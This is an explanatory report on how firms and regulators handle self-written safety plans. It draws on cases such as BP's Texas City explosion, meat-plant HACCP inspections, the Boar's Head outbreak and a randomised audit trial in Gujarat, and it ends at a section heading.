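| Inspect, test and repair critical equipment | Managers knew that three instruments and valves on the tower were faulty, but the unit started without repairs |
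| Review changes to equipment, chemicals and procedures | BP did not formally review the effects of budget and staff cuts, and the rule did not require it to |
| Check safety before starting new or modified equipment | Staff skipped a check, required by BP's own policy, that would have cleared people from the area |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses | BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had investigated only two of eight earlier releases as safety incidents |
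| Audit compliance and correct the faults | A 2004 audit found serious weaknesses in maintenance, training and other areas |

PSM also requires firms to consult employees, oversee contractors, control welding and similar work, and plan for emergencies.

The refinery had many of the things an inspector might ask to see. A process safety manager and four coordinators led the hazard analyses and oversaw reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year. When BP's head office issued a process safety standard in 2001, the refinery concluded that its programme already met it.

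But some of the documents recorded work that nobody had done properly. Staff had ticked off the review of where to put the trailers without seriously analysing the danger. They had also dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible, although the liquid had risen above the level transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of startups in the previous five years. Managers had not reviewed the refinery's computer records that showed this.

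The unit's risk plan therefore left out the hazard that destroyed it. The omission could have been a failure of competence, since a team that didn't know about the earlier startups might have believed the tower was safe. The decisions about money are better evidence about motivation and governance.

### What BP paid for and rewarded

Much of the Texas City refinery's decline began under Amoco, which owned it until merging with BP in 1999. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After the merger, BP's chief executive called for a further cut of at least 25% in operating costs, and Texas City came close to achieving it. The head of another BP refinery thought the target was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, so local managers had some power to resist.

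In 2002, BP's own analysts blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of reduced maintenance, and a related study recommended spending another $235 million. That year engineers also proposed connecting the unit's vent stack to a flare, which burns escaping gas safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. Late in 2004, senior executives asked for another 25% cut in the refinery's budget. Its manager objected but reversed less than half of the cut, although the refinery had just made more than $1 billion in profit.

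The executives had some grounds for their view. An industry comparison suggested that Texas City already spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its maintenance spending had risen by 33% in 2003 and 2004. But much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The high spending was partly a result of the earlier cuts, and someone who looked only at the total could mistake it for waste.

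Managers' bonuses also depended more on cost than on safety, with cost measures making up 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, in which BP counted a death the same as any other injury. Managers could improve that rate by preventing falls and cuts, even if the pipes kept corroding. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but BP still raised the site's bonuses.

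A change to the bonus formula gives more direct evidence that pay mattered. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus depended partly on finishing a list of process safety tasks, such as correcting faults found by audits. The share finished on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the removal of this measure. The refinery also had budget cuts and a reorganisation in those years, which may explain part of the decline. If the bonus change explains much of it, some of the refinery's apparent commitment to safety in 2002 was a response to pay.

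### What the board knew

BP's directors received a much more favourable picture of safety than people at the Texas City refinery did. Each refinery sent safety reports to the refining executive's staff, who combined them before passing them up. The division's 2004 report to the chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety but left out that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

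The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, found that figures from BP's five American refineries no longer showed how each one was doing by the time they formally reached the head of the division. The directors did have some warning, because annual reports to a board committee between 1999 and 2005 described risks from poorly maintained equipment and what managers proposed to do about them. Still, the panel concluded that BP's safety systems worked much less well than the company thought.

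Senior executives below the board knew more. They saw the 2002 study, and in February 2005 they attended a presentation on the three deaths, the budget cuts and a survey in which employees described a strong fear of disaster. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they had considered intervening but held back because injury rates were improving. Better reports to the board would therefore have helped only if the directors had known what to ask. No director had a background in refining or process safety, and in 2007 the agency called on BP to appoint one who did.

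The two investigations reached different but compatible conclusions about the role of money. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had damaged safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. Both can be true because a budget cut can make a plant dangerous even if nobody intends it to. BP had also instructed the panel not to assign blame or duplicate the search for the accident's causes.

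The panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, which suggests that the problem went beyond one bad site. But relations between managers and workers varied, as they did in the mines. They were open and trusting at Cherry Point in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Some of the weaknesses also seemed to date from before BP bought the refineries, so its board did not create them all.

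After a plant explodes, investigators can easily find warnings that someone ignored. The panel pointed out that other companies had also relied on injury rates to judge process safety. Most of those companies' refineries did not explode. The case shows how budgets, bonuses and filtered reports can weaken a safety plan, but measuring how much they raise the risk would require comparing the refinery with similar ones that had no disaster.

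### The penalties, and what changed

OSHA had done little to make neglect expensive. In the 20 years before the explosion, the refinery had at least ten fatal or other serious incidents, which killed ten workers, and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines. It made only one planned PSM inspection there, in 1998. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then the largest fine in OSHA's history. That was about 2% of the refinery's profit for the previous year.

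The accident caused losses of over $1.5 billion, far more than the fine. If the chance of such a disaster was 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss was $15 million a year, and the company might have spent heavily to avoid it. Its managers had less reason to, because one who stayed for two years had only about a 2% chance of being there when it happened, while savings on maintenance would improve his results immediately. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the panel's review. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that people there found it easier to neglect equipment because the consequences might come on "someone else's watch".

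BP's practice changed slowly after 2005. Two more serious accidents occurred at Texas City within months. By the time the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel reported, BP had committed more money and staff, and head office had begun to track several measures of process safety. The panel thought relations between managers and workers were improving at Texas City but much work remained. In 2009 OSHA proposed a further $87 million in penalties, largely because it found that BP had not corrected hazards covered by its 2005 settlement. In 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million to settle that part of the case.

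BP's later accidents show that the very expensive disaster at Texas City did not make the company safe everywhere, but we can't tell from them whether its refineries became safer on average. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, one of the five refineries that the panel had reviewed. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 while drilling a well for BP, but BP was leasing the rig from Transocean for a different division, and PSM did not cover it.

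### Pressure to meet profit forecasts

Profit pressure like that at Texas City affects every listed company. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's profit, and the share price can fall sharply if the company misses them. A company that is about to fall slightly short can sometimes close the gap by cutting training or making employees work faster.

If companies compromise safety to meet earnings forecasts, injuries should be highest at those that just reach the forecast. A company that beats it easily doesn't need to compromise safety, and one that misses it either didn't try or couldn't save enough. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found this pattern in OSHA's injury records for 2002 to 2011. Their sample, which they describe in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), had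 35,350 annual records from the workplaces of 868 companies.

About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. Caskey and Ozel estimate the increase at 5% to 15% after allowing for other differences. Companies that met or just beat the forecast also had more injuries when they had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, or increased output per employee.

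In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link between profit pressure and injuries was weaker in three settings: highly unionised industries, states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Profit pressure therefore seems to do less damage when injuries have consequences that managers notice. This fits the economic model of the firm, but Caskey and Ozel suggest that people under pressure may overlook safety, which is closer to the idea of limited attention.

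The study cannot prove that forecasts cause injuries. A factory rushing to fill a large order might have more accidents and also reach its forecast. But that explanation does not easily account for companies that beat the forecast by a wide margin, since many of them were presumably busy too. Under-reporting could hide part of the effect if managers who adjust their accounts to reach a target also adjust their injury records.

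Most of these workplaces were subject to OSHA's ordinary standards, which often prescribe specific precautions such as machine guards. The sample left out financial companies and regulated industries. The study therefore shows that owners' expectations can matter when firms face the same general rules, but not whether they matter more when a rule requires firms to write their own plans. That seems likely, because such a rule leaves more choices to a manager who wants to save money, but it is an inference.

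Financial markets can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. In the published version, the link was stronger at companies with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, where an outside observer has the most to add. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's findings, because analysts' profit targets may encourage managers to cut corners even if analysts' questions make the results harder to hide. Analysts may also prefer to follow well-run companies, which could explain part of the link, although the researchers used several methods to reduce that problem.

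Companies with more analysts were also more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts, according to the earlier draft. The same companies invested more in safety in other ways, so this does not prove that such clauses prevent injuries. Texas City already had safety-linked pay, but the bonus rewarded fewer minor injuries, so managers concentrated on those.

Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and externalities*, offer a more general reason to worry about performance pay. When monitoring managers is expensive, shareholders rely more on paying them for results. This encourages managers to find better ways of making money, but also to make money in ways that harm other people. One of their examples is a drug company that markets opioids aggressively and pays far less in damages than addiction costs society. According to a summary of the paper, its model and data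 both support a link between costly monitoring, performance pay and more harmful production. If so, a pay plan that serves shareholders well can still harm everybody else.

### Who owns the firm, and who sits on the board

If outside shareholders' demands are part of the problem, companies that don't face those demands might do less harm. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, tested this with data on greenhouse gas emissions in the United States from 2007 to 2016. They compared companies listed on a stock exchange with independent private companies and with private companies backed by financial sponsors such as private equity funds.

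Shive and Forster found that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. They allowed for industry, location, year and many characteristics of each firm, so the result is not simply due to private and listed companies being in different industries. Sponsor-backed companies were no different from listed ones, which suggests that a stock market listing is not itself the problem. Both kinds answer to investors who mainly want a financial return, whereas the owner of an independent firm may care about other things, including the firm's reputation.

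But companies choose how to raise money. An owner who wants to expand quickly may sell shares and also put growth ahead of the environment, in which case the sale did not cause the pollution. The penalties are a weaker measure than the emissions, since the agency might inspect large listed companies more often.

Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions. Shive and Forster suggest that closer oversight may explain this. But adding directors might not lower emissions, because large boards may be a sign of something else, such as a company's age or public profile.

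The theory in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts instead that companies with large controlling shareholders will pollute more. Suppose a filter would cost a company $10 million. A founder with half the shares would lose $5 million if the company installed it, while someone with a millionth of the shares would lose $10. If they live in the same town, both get the same cleaner air, so the small shareholder should be keener on the filter.

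Shive and Forster's results do not fit this neatly, because independent private companies usually have only a few owners. A possible explanation is that small shareholders rarely make the decisions. They may prefer cleaner air, but a manager whose bonus depends on profit runs the plant. A controlling founder can decide for himself, so his values matter more, whether he is unusually careful or unusually reckless. Neither work looks at founder-controlled companies separately, and a comparison of averages could miss founders' influence if some made their companies much safer and others much more dangerous.

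Boards can also set up committees to check that the company obeys the law. Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Board Compliance*, studied these committees at American listed companies. Even in finance and pharmaceuticals, where they were most common, no more than 30% of companies had one. Companies that had set one up at least two years earlier were less likely to face federal prosecution, but those that had set one up in the past year were more likely to.

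The second result probably reflects boards hurrying to look responsible after learning of misconduct. The first may mean that a committee works once it has been in place for some time. However, companies with more independent directors were also more likely to have a committee, so those directors may have prevented misconduct instead.

Neither comparison directly tests management-based regulation. Federal law put few limits on greenhouse gases in the years Shive and Forster studied, so their emissions results mainly show what companies did voluntarily. The comparison of compliance committees is closer to a direct test, because the government reduces penalties for companies with an effective compliance programme, but this encourages companies to plan without requiring it.

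### Nuclear plants with new owners

American nuclear power offers a better test of ownership because the owners changed while the plants and the safety regulator stayed the same. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor, and the prices they could charge largely covered their costs. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

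Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at those reactors with changes at the ones that utilities kept, the method that Minor and Parrett used for juice. In a 2014 article on the research, Hausman lists her measures as unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them improved at the reactors with new owners, but the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. These reactors also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

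Hausman's explanation is that safety problems became more expensive for owners. A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so every idle day loses money. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $25 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, a shutdown loses $600,000 a day. A month-long shutdown loses $18 million, nearly as much as OSHA's record fine against BP. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices lost less from a shutdown.

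Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in Hausman's data and methods and found a much smaller reduction in unplanned reactor shutdowns. The result is fragile, because the reduction was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their criticism concerns only one of Hausman's measures, and she defended her work in a reply, *Comment* (2019). Together, the studies give little reason to think that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but only weak evidence that they made them safer.

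That conclusion is also limited because none of these measures captures the chance of a meltdown, and an owner could in principle have fewer shutdowns by running a reactor when it ought to stop. US nuclear rules combine management duties, such as quality assurance programmes, with detailed technical limits and frequent inspection, so the results cannot be credited to firms' own planning.

### When can oversight outweigh ownership?

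Hausman's findings are sometimes a better fit for the idea that owners' incentives matter than for the idea that strong regulation makes them irrelevant. If safety improved because the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown, then the change in ownership helped. Lei and Tsai's weaker result is closer to what we would expect if strict oversight kept safety much the same whoever owned the plant.

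Hausman points out that her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running to avoid losing $600,000 a day. The law also limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe, so fear of the worst accident would not be reason enough to prevent it. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has little future profit to protect and may decide that some repairs are not worth making.

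BP also lost money when its Texas City refinery stopped running. A fire in 2004 did $30 million of damage, and shutdowns kept the refinery near the bottom of industry rankings for reliability. But no regulator made BP stop and repair the worn equipment, so managers could postpone the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant, whereas OSHA made its only planned PSM inspection of the refinery seven years before the explosion. Nuclear companies also answer to an industry body that monitors their operations closely.

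The difference suggests that the prospect of heavy losses from accidents makes a firm more careful only if managers bear some of the cost before a disaster happens. A regulator can impose that cost early by closing a plant or ordering repairs, and a board can do so by tying pay to overdue inspections and the condition of equipment. Comparing two industries cannot prove this, since reactors and refineries differ in many other ways, but the idea fits Caskey and Ozel's finding that profit pressure was less closely linked to injuries where injuries had more visible costs.

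Strong oversight is also uneven. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling inspectors' experience raised the plants' emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The change is small, but the industry has strict rules and a regulator with far more power than OSHA had at Texas City.

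## Can inspectors tell a working plan from a paper one?

Oversight can make up for an owner's weak incentives only if inspectors recognise a plan that nobody follows, and often they don't. They can easily see whether a plan exists and whether its records are complete, but it is much harder to tell whether the firm looked seriously for hazards or whether the work matches the records. Early reviews of HACCP found serious gaps at meat plants that inspectors visited daily, and California inspectors enforcing a similar workplace rule often asked only whether the employer had a written programme. Independent measurement helps, as in a trial in India where private auditors reported pollution far more accurately once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

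### Why a paper plan is hard to spot

Suppose two roast beef plants give an inspector identical folders, each with a flow chart, a list of hazards and a year of chilling temperatures within the limits. Employees at one plant measured the temperatures, while those at the other made them up at the end of each week. The inspector could tell which plant was which only by standing at the chiller and watching.

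The inspector also knows less about the hazards than the firm does. Because good management differs from plant to plant, he has no fixed standard for judging a plan, as he would if the rule set a cooking temperature. His main evidence is therefore the firm's own records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of HACCP who warned that firms have little reason not to falsify these records unless the law protects whistleblowers.

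The firm itself may not know whether its plan works. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, argue that companies have good reasons not to test their compliance programmes. A test costs money, may embarrass the staff who designed the programme, and creates a record that prosecutors or plaintiffs can use. Without test results, outsiders tend to judge a programme by its budget, its apparent good intentions and how closely it resembles what other firms do. Garrett and Mitchell reviewed Fortune 100 companies' disclosures and found that almost all described an extensive compliance apparatus, but few described any systematic attempt to measure its effects. Some may have run tests and kept the results private.

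Regulators may not want a test either, because a bad result would reflect badly on a programme they had imposed. In 2008 the engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty to violating American law on foreign bribery and accepted four years of supervision by outside monitors. When reporters asked for the monitors' reports, the Department of Justice objected, arguing in part that they would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. Garrett and Mitchell find it hard to understand why prosecutors would not want other companies to have that roadmap.

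They propose that the law require companies to report how they test their programmes and bar opponents from using those reports in court. This resembles the audit privilege that Guerrero and Innes linked to lower pollution.

### The first reviews of food safety plans

In 2000 and 2001, FSIS sent teams to examine HACCP plans in depth at 47 meat and poultry plants. The teams found significant violations at 44, according to *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42 of those plants, and the plan lacked adequate control points at 35.

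Some of the gaps were basic. One plant tested a product for dangerous bacteria but had not listed bacteria as a likely hazard, so it had no control point for them. Another listed a biological hazard in the animals arriving for slaughter but named government inspection as the control, although the rule makes the plant responsible for control. The bacterium that had prompted the review was missing from fifteen plants' lists of likely hazards.

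FSIS chose these plants because it already had concerns about their safety. Thirty-one had failed two consecutive sets of Salmonella tests, and another 12 had tested positive for Listeria or a dangerous strain of E. coli. The results therefore don't show how common bad plans were among the country's 5,000 or so plants.

FSIS also reviewed randomly chosen plants. At about 91% of the plants sampled in three districts, inspectors had failed to record deficiencies in basic requirements. Most often, the plant lacked documents to support its hazard analysis. In those cases, inspectors were accepting analyses whose basis they could not have checked. This doesn't prove the food was unsafe, since a plant can control a hazard well without documenting it properly.

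The in-depth reviews are also better evidence about inspectors than about plants. FSIS inspected meat plants every day, yet at 10 of 43 plants where the teams found serious problems with how the plant carried out HACCP, inspectors had recorded no HACCP violation in the previous 12 months. One of the ten had skipped its annual reassessment and kept temperature records that omitted the time of each check. An inspector wouldn't need scientific training to notice either problem. Nationwide, inspectors recorded no HACCP violation at 55% of plants in all of fiscal 2001. FSIS officials were surprised, and one said that such inspectors might not understand their responsibilities.

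Inspectors' competence was part of the problem. Of FSIS's 7,500 inspectors, about 3,400 stood on slaughter lines checking carcasses by sight, touch and smell. The rest oversaw HACCP, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, so FSIS did not expect them to. An inspector could therefore confirm every day that a plant was following its plan, even if the plan left out the main hazard.

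FSIS had begun to appoint officers who could judge the science, but by May 2002 it had only 32, and one official thought it might need 500. In one district, these officers reviewed 59 plants, starting with those that showed signs of trouble. FSIS then suspended three, warned 17 that it intended to take enforcement action and told 24 to reassess their plans.

FDA inspectors did assess fish processors' plans, but they came about once a year and looked at only one or two of a firm's products. GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001) estimated that in 48% of inspections in three major seafood districts, the firm was not processing the chosen product that day. The inspector could then check only the paperwork, and generally did not return, because the districts lacked the staff.

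Inspectors found that of 2,470 products that needed a plan in 1999, 542 had none and 1,080 had plans with serious deficiencies, so only about a third had a plan that passed. The FDA pointed out that its grading was strict, since a plan had to get all five main parts right to pass. The share of plans that passed had risen from 31% to 44% in a year.

Honest records can also be wrong. In about 30% of the inspection reports that GAO sampled, the inspector had found thermometers or other instruments that the firm had not calibrated properly. An employee at such a plant could honestly record every reading without knowing that the fish had become dangerously warm.

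A plan could meet all the FDA's requirements and still omit a hazard that the agency's own guidance had left out. The FDA advised firms and inspectors not to treat methylmercury, which can damage the nervous system, as a likely hazard. Yet nine of 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish had met or exceeded the agency's limit. The FDA reasoned that most commercial fish contain very little methylmercury and that people seldom eat the species with the most. That judgement may have been sensible, but an inspector who compared plans with the guidance would have had no reason to question it.

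### What California's inspectors looked for

The food reviews show what inspectors missed, but not whether better checking would have made anyone safer. A study of workplace injuries in California comes closer to answering that, because it compares inspectors' citations with what happened afterwards.

Since July 1991, every employer in California has had to set up an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The programme must be in writing, name the people responsible for it, and include ways to find and correct hazards, investigate injuries and train employees. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces this duty alongside standards for particular hazards, such as unguarded machines.

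RAND, an American research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011 draft) describes two tests. The first examined whether workplaces that broke the rule had worse safety records before the inspection. The second examined whether injuries fell after a citation, compared with injuries at other workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected. The study covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but not construction or farming.

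| What the inspector cited | Safety record before the inspection | Injuries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | Better than at workplaces that had not broken the rule | No effect |
| A specific failure, such as not training employees, correcting hazards or investigating accidents | Worse than at workplaces that had not broken the rule | Fell in one set of data, with no effect in another |

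ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012), a trade magazine's account of the published study, reports that the fall after citations for specific failures was more than 20% over two years. The pattern was most consistent for training, where cited employers had worse records beforehand and improved afterwards.

Employers without a written programme had better safety records than those that obeyed the rule, but they were mainly small, non-union workplaces that Cal/OSHA was inspecting for the first time. A small firm can work safely without writing much down. Some firms with a written programme might also have been neglecting it without the inspector finding out. Cal/OSHA's leaders told the researchers that inspectors often only asked whether the document existed. Inspectors cited specific failures in only about 5% of inspections.

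The contrast suggests that checking for a document does little, while checking whether the employer trains people and fixes hazards can prevent injuries. But workplaces with specific failures may also have improved because they started with worse records, which left more room to improve, and because a bad year is often followed by a more normal one by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out injuries from the year of the inspection, and they found improvement even where no accident had prompted the visit. Inspectors who ask detailed questions may also make managers pay more attention to safety in general, whichever failure they cite.

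The data set that showed no effect is another reason for caution. It came from injury reports that employers had to file for workers' compensation, but many were missing because the state did not penalise employers who failed to file. The data that showed a decline mainly covered workplaces with at least 40 employees, so the result may not apply to very small firms.

The researchers found no sign that workplace deaths in California fell faster than in other states after the rule took effect. Weak enforcement could explain this. Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's 700,000 workplaces a year, and ISHN puts the average penalty for breaking the rule at $125. If every workplace were equally likely to be inspected, an employer without a programme would face an expected penalty of about $1.60 a year. The expected penalty was higher in dangerous industries, which Cal/OSHA inspected more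 often, but it would rarely have exceeded the cost of writing a programme. On first visits, inspectors found missing programmes as often in the late 2000s as in the 1990s. Employers were much less likely to break the rule again once Cal/OSHA had cited them.

Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep looking for physical hazards but, when they find one, ask the managers how their programme allowed it to appear. Suppose an inspector finds a saw without a guard. Perhaps nobody had surveyed that part of the workshop, or an employee had reported the missing guard and the manager had ignored it. The inspector learns more about the programme from either answer than from the written version. British inspectors already do much the same with the risk assessments that employers there must carry out.

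These conversations would lengthen each visit, so an agency with the same staff would make fewer visits. Cal/OSHA has struggled to fill its existing posts. The California State Auditor found that 32% were vacant in the 2023–24 fiscal year, and that many district offices had higher vacancy rates.

### Boar's Head

Inspectors may also see that a plant is failing to control its hazards, and yet nobody stops production. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), Listeria in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill in 19 states between May and November 2024, and ten of them died.

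Inspectors knew about the plant's condition. After the recall began, FSIS released 69 reports of noncompliance there. Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak* says they included live and dead insects, mildew, and black and green mould. FSIS had also carried out a broader assessment in 2022. Bill Marler's *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*, a post by a lawyer who specialises in food poisoning, quotes its final paragraph. The assessors warned that the violations they had found could affect the plant's ability to make safe food if it did not deal with them adequately, but concluded that "No follow up visit is necessary."

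Part of the reason may be that the inspection system handles each violation separately. An inspector writes a noncompliance record, the plant states how it will fix the problem and keep it from recurring, and production usually continues. Under the HACCP rules, repeated violations indicate that the plant's whole system is inadequate, but someone first has to recognise them as repeats.

GAO found in 2002 that FSIS was bad at tracking repeat violations. At 16 plants with frequent violations, inspectors marked 559 of 1,180 records as repeats, including more than 100 at a single plant, but they had no uniform criteria. At one plant, an inspector recorded faecal contamination twice in five days and did not link the two records. Coglianese and Lazer think such record-keeping is harder under a management-based rule, because violations depend on each plant's circumstances and are hard to sort into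 standard categories.

Even when FSIS suspended a plant, it generally put the suspension on hold, often on the same day, so the plant could keep operating while it made corrections. FSIS's guidance allowed these holds to last up to 90 days, but in the three districts GAO examined, they lasted ten months on average.

These findings were more than 20 years old by the time of the outbreak, and FSIS had promised in 2002 to set clearer criteria, so the findings cannot show what went wrong at Jarratt. But the plant's history fits the same pattern of many recorded violations and no decisive response.

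Divided responsibility may have contributed too. Jarratt was under federal jurisdiction, but state employees inspected it under an agreement with FSIS. In its 2025 review, FSIS identified inadequate sanitation as a key contributing factor. ProFood World, a trade publication, reports that the agency found meat residue on equipment, condensation dripping onto food, and cracks and broken flooring where bacteria could survive. According to Meat+Poultry, FSIS also saw a need to improve its own sampling, inspector training, Listeria policy and oversight of plants that state employees inspect.

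FSIS was partly judging itself, so an outside view would be useful. The Department of Agriculture's Inspector General opened a separate inquiry into the department's handling of the plant (Henderson, 2024, *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*). Boar's Head closed the plant in September 2024. When the company prepared to reopen it in August 2025, FSIS took over inspections from the state and planned 90 days of closer monitoring (Henderson, 2025, *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials*).

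The warnings were less clear than they can seem. Fortune (2025) reported that inspectors had found similar problems at three other Boar's Head plants over about six years, including what one inspector called "general filth" at a plant in Indiana. Investigators traced the outbreak only to Jarratt. If inspectors record mould and dripping condensation at several plants and only one has an outbreak, FSIS can't tell from the records alone which plant to close. But the records do suggest that the trouble went beyond one site's managers, and head office could have compared the four plants long before journalists obtained the records through freedom of information requests.

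### Auditors whom the firm pays

Private auditors can make up for a shortage of inspectors, and the EPA has tried them out for its chemical accident rule. But auditors whom the firm chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan divided 473 of these factories at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made several changes:

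- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported about 7% of factories as over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% were. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time were also more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

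The factories also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at those that had polluted most. Better information can have this effect only if factories expect the regulator to act on it, and in Gujarat the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the central fund, without having the auditors' work rechecked, might get a much smaller improvement.

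A larger study suggests that who pays also matters when auditors judge working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before or had less training. The factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways, so this study cannot isolate the effect of payment as the Gujarat trial did.

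The method used in Gujarat also relied on measurements that a second person could repeat. An engineer can test the same chimney again and compare the two numbers, but there is no single correct number for the quality of a hazard analysis. A regulator could still have a second auditor repeat parts of the work, such as checking the thermometers, watching a shift or asking employees what training they had received. Wide disagreement between the two auditors would mean that at least one report was unreliable, but auditors who agreed might both have missed the same hazard, particularly if they had relied on the firm to tell them where to look.

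## Can outside pressure make up for weak commitment?

Accurate inspections and audits change little unless bad results have consequences for the firm. Pressure from regulators, neighbours or other firms can make reluctant managers act more like committed ones, but mostly in matters outsiders can check. Members of a voluntary American programme without penalties cut their pollution no faster than other chemical firms. Firms that had promised to audit themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely. But interviews in Australian mining suggest that frequent prosecution can make managers stop sharing information the regulator needs.

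### A programme without penalties

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Bhopal and other accidents had damaged every company's reputation, because most people did not distinguish one chemical firm from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

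Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Firms set their own targets, as they would under a management-based law. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum, so a firm could in practice comply by using less office paper.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association hoped that executives of lagging firms would be embarrassed in front of their peers, that members would learn from each other and that attitudes would gradually change.

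King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions each facility reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, weighted them by toxicity (a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol), and compared the total with what they would expect for the facility's size and branch of the industry. Only 130 firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

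Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused.

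King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined to avoid scrutiny, since activists and regulators find it harder to pick out a heavy polluter that has signed the same codes as a careful company. The programme seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. If the public stopped blaming the whole industry for each accident, members would have had less reason to press the worst performers among them to improve.

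Reputational pressure may work better when outsiders can tell firms apart. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley studied environmental ratings of thousands of public companies and found that they affected pollution at the rated companies and at their peers, according to The Society Pages.

### Were the members just harder cases?

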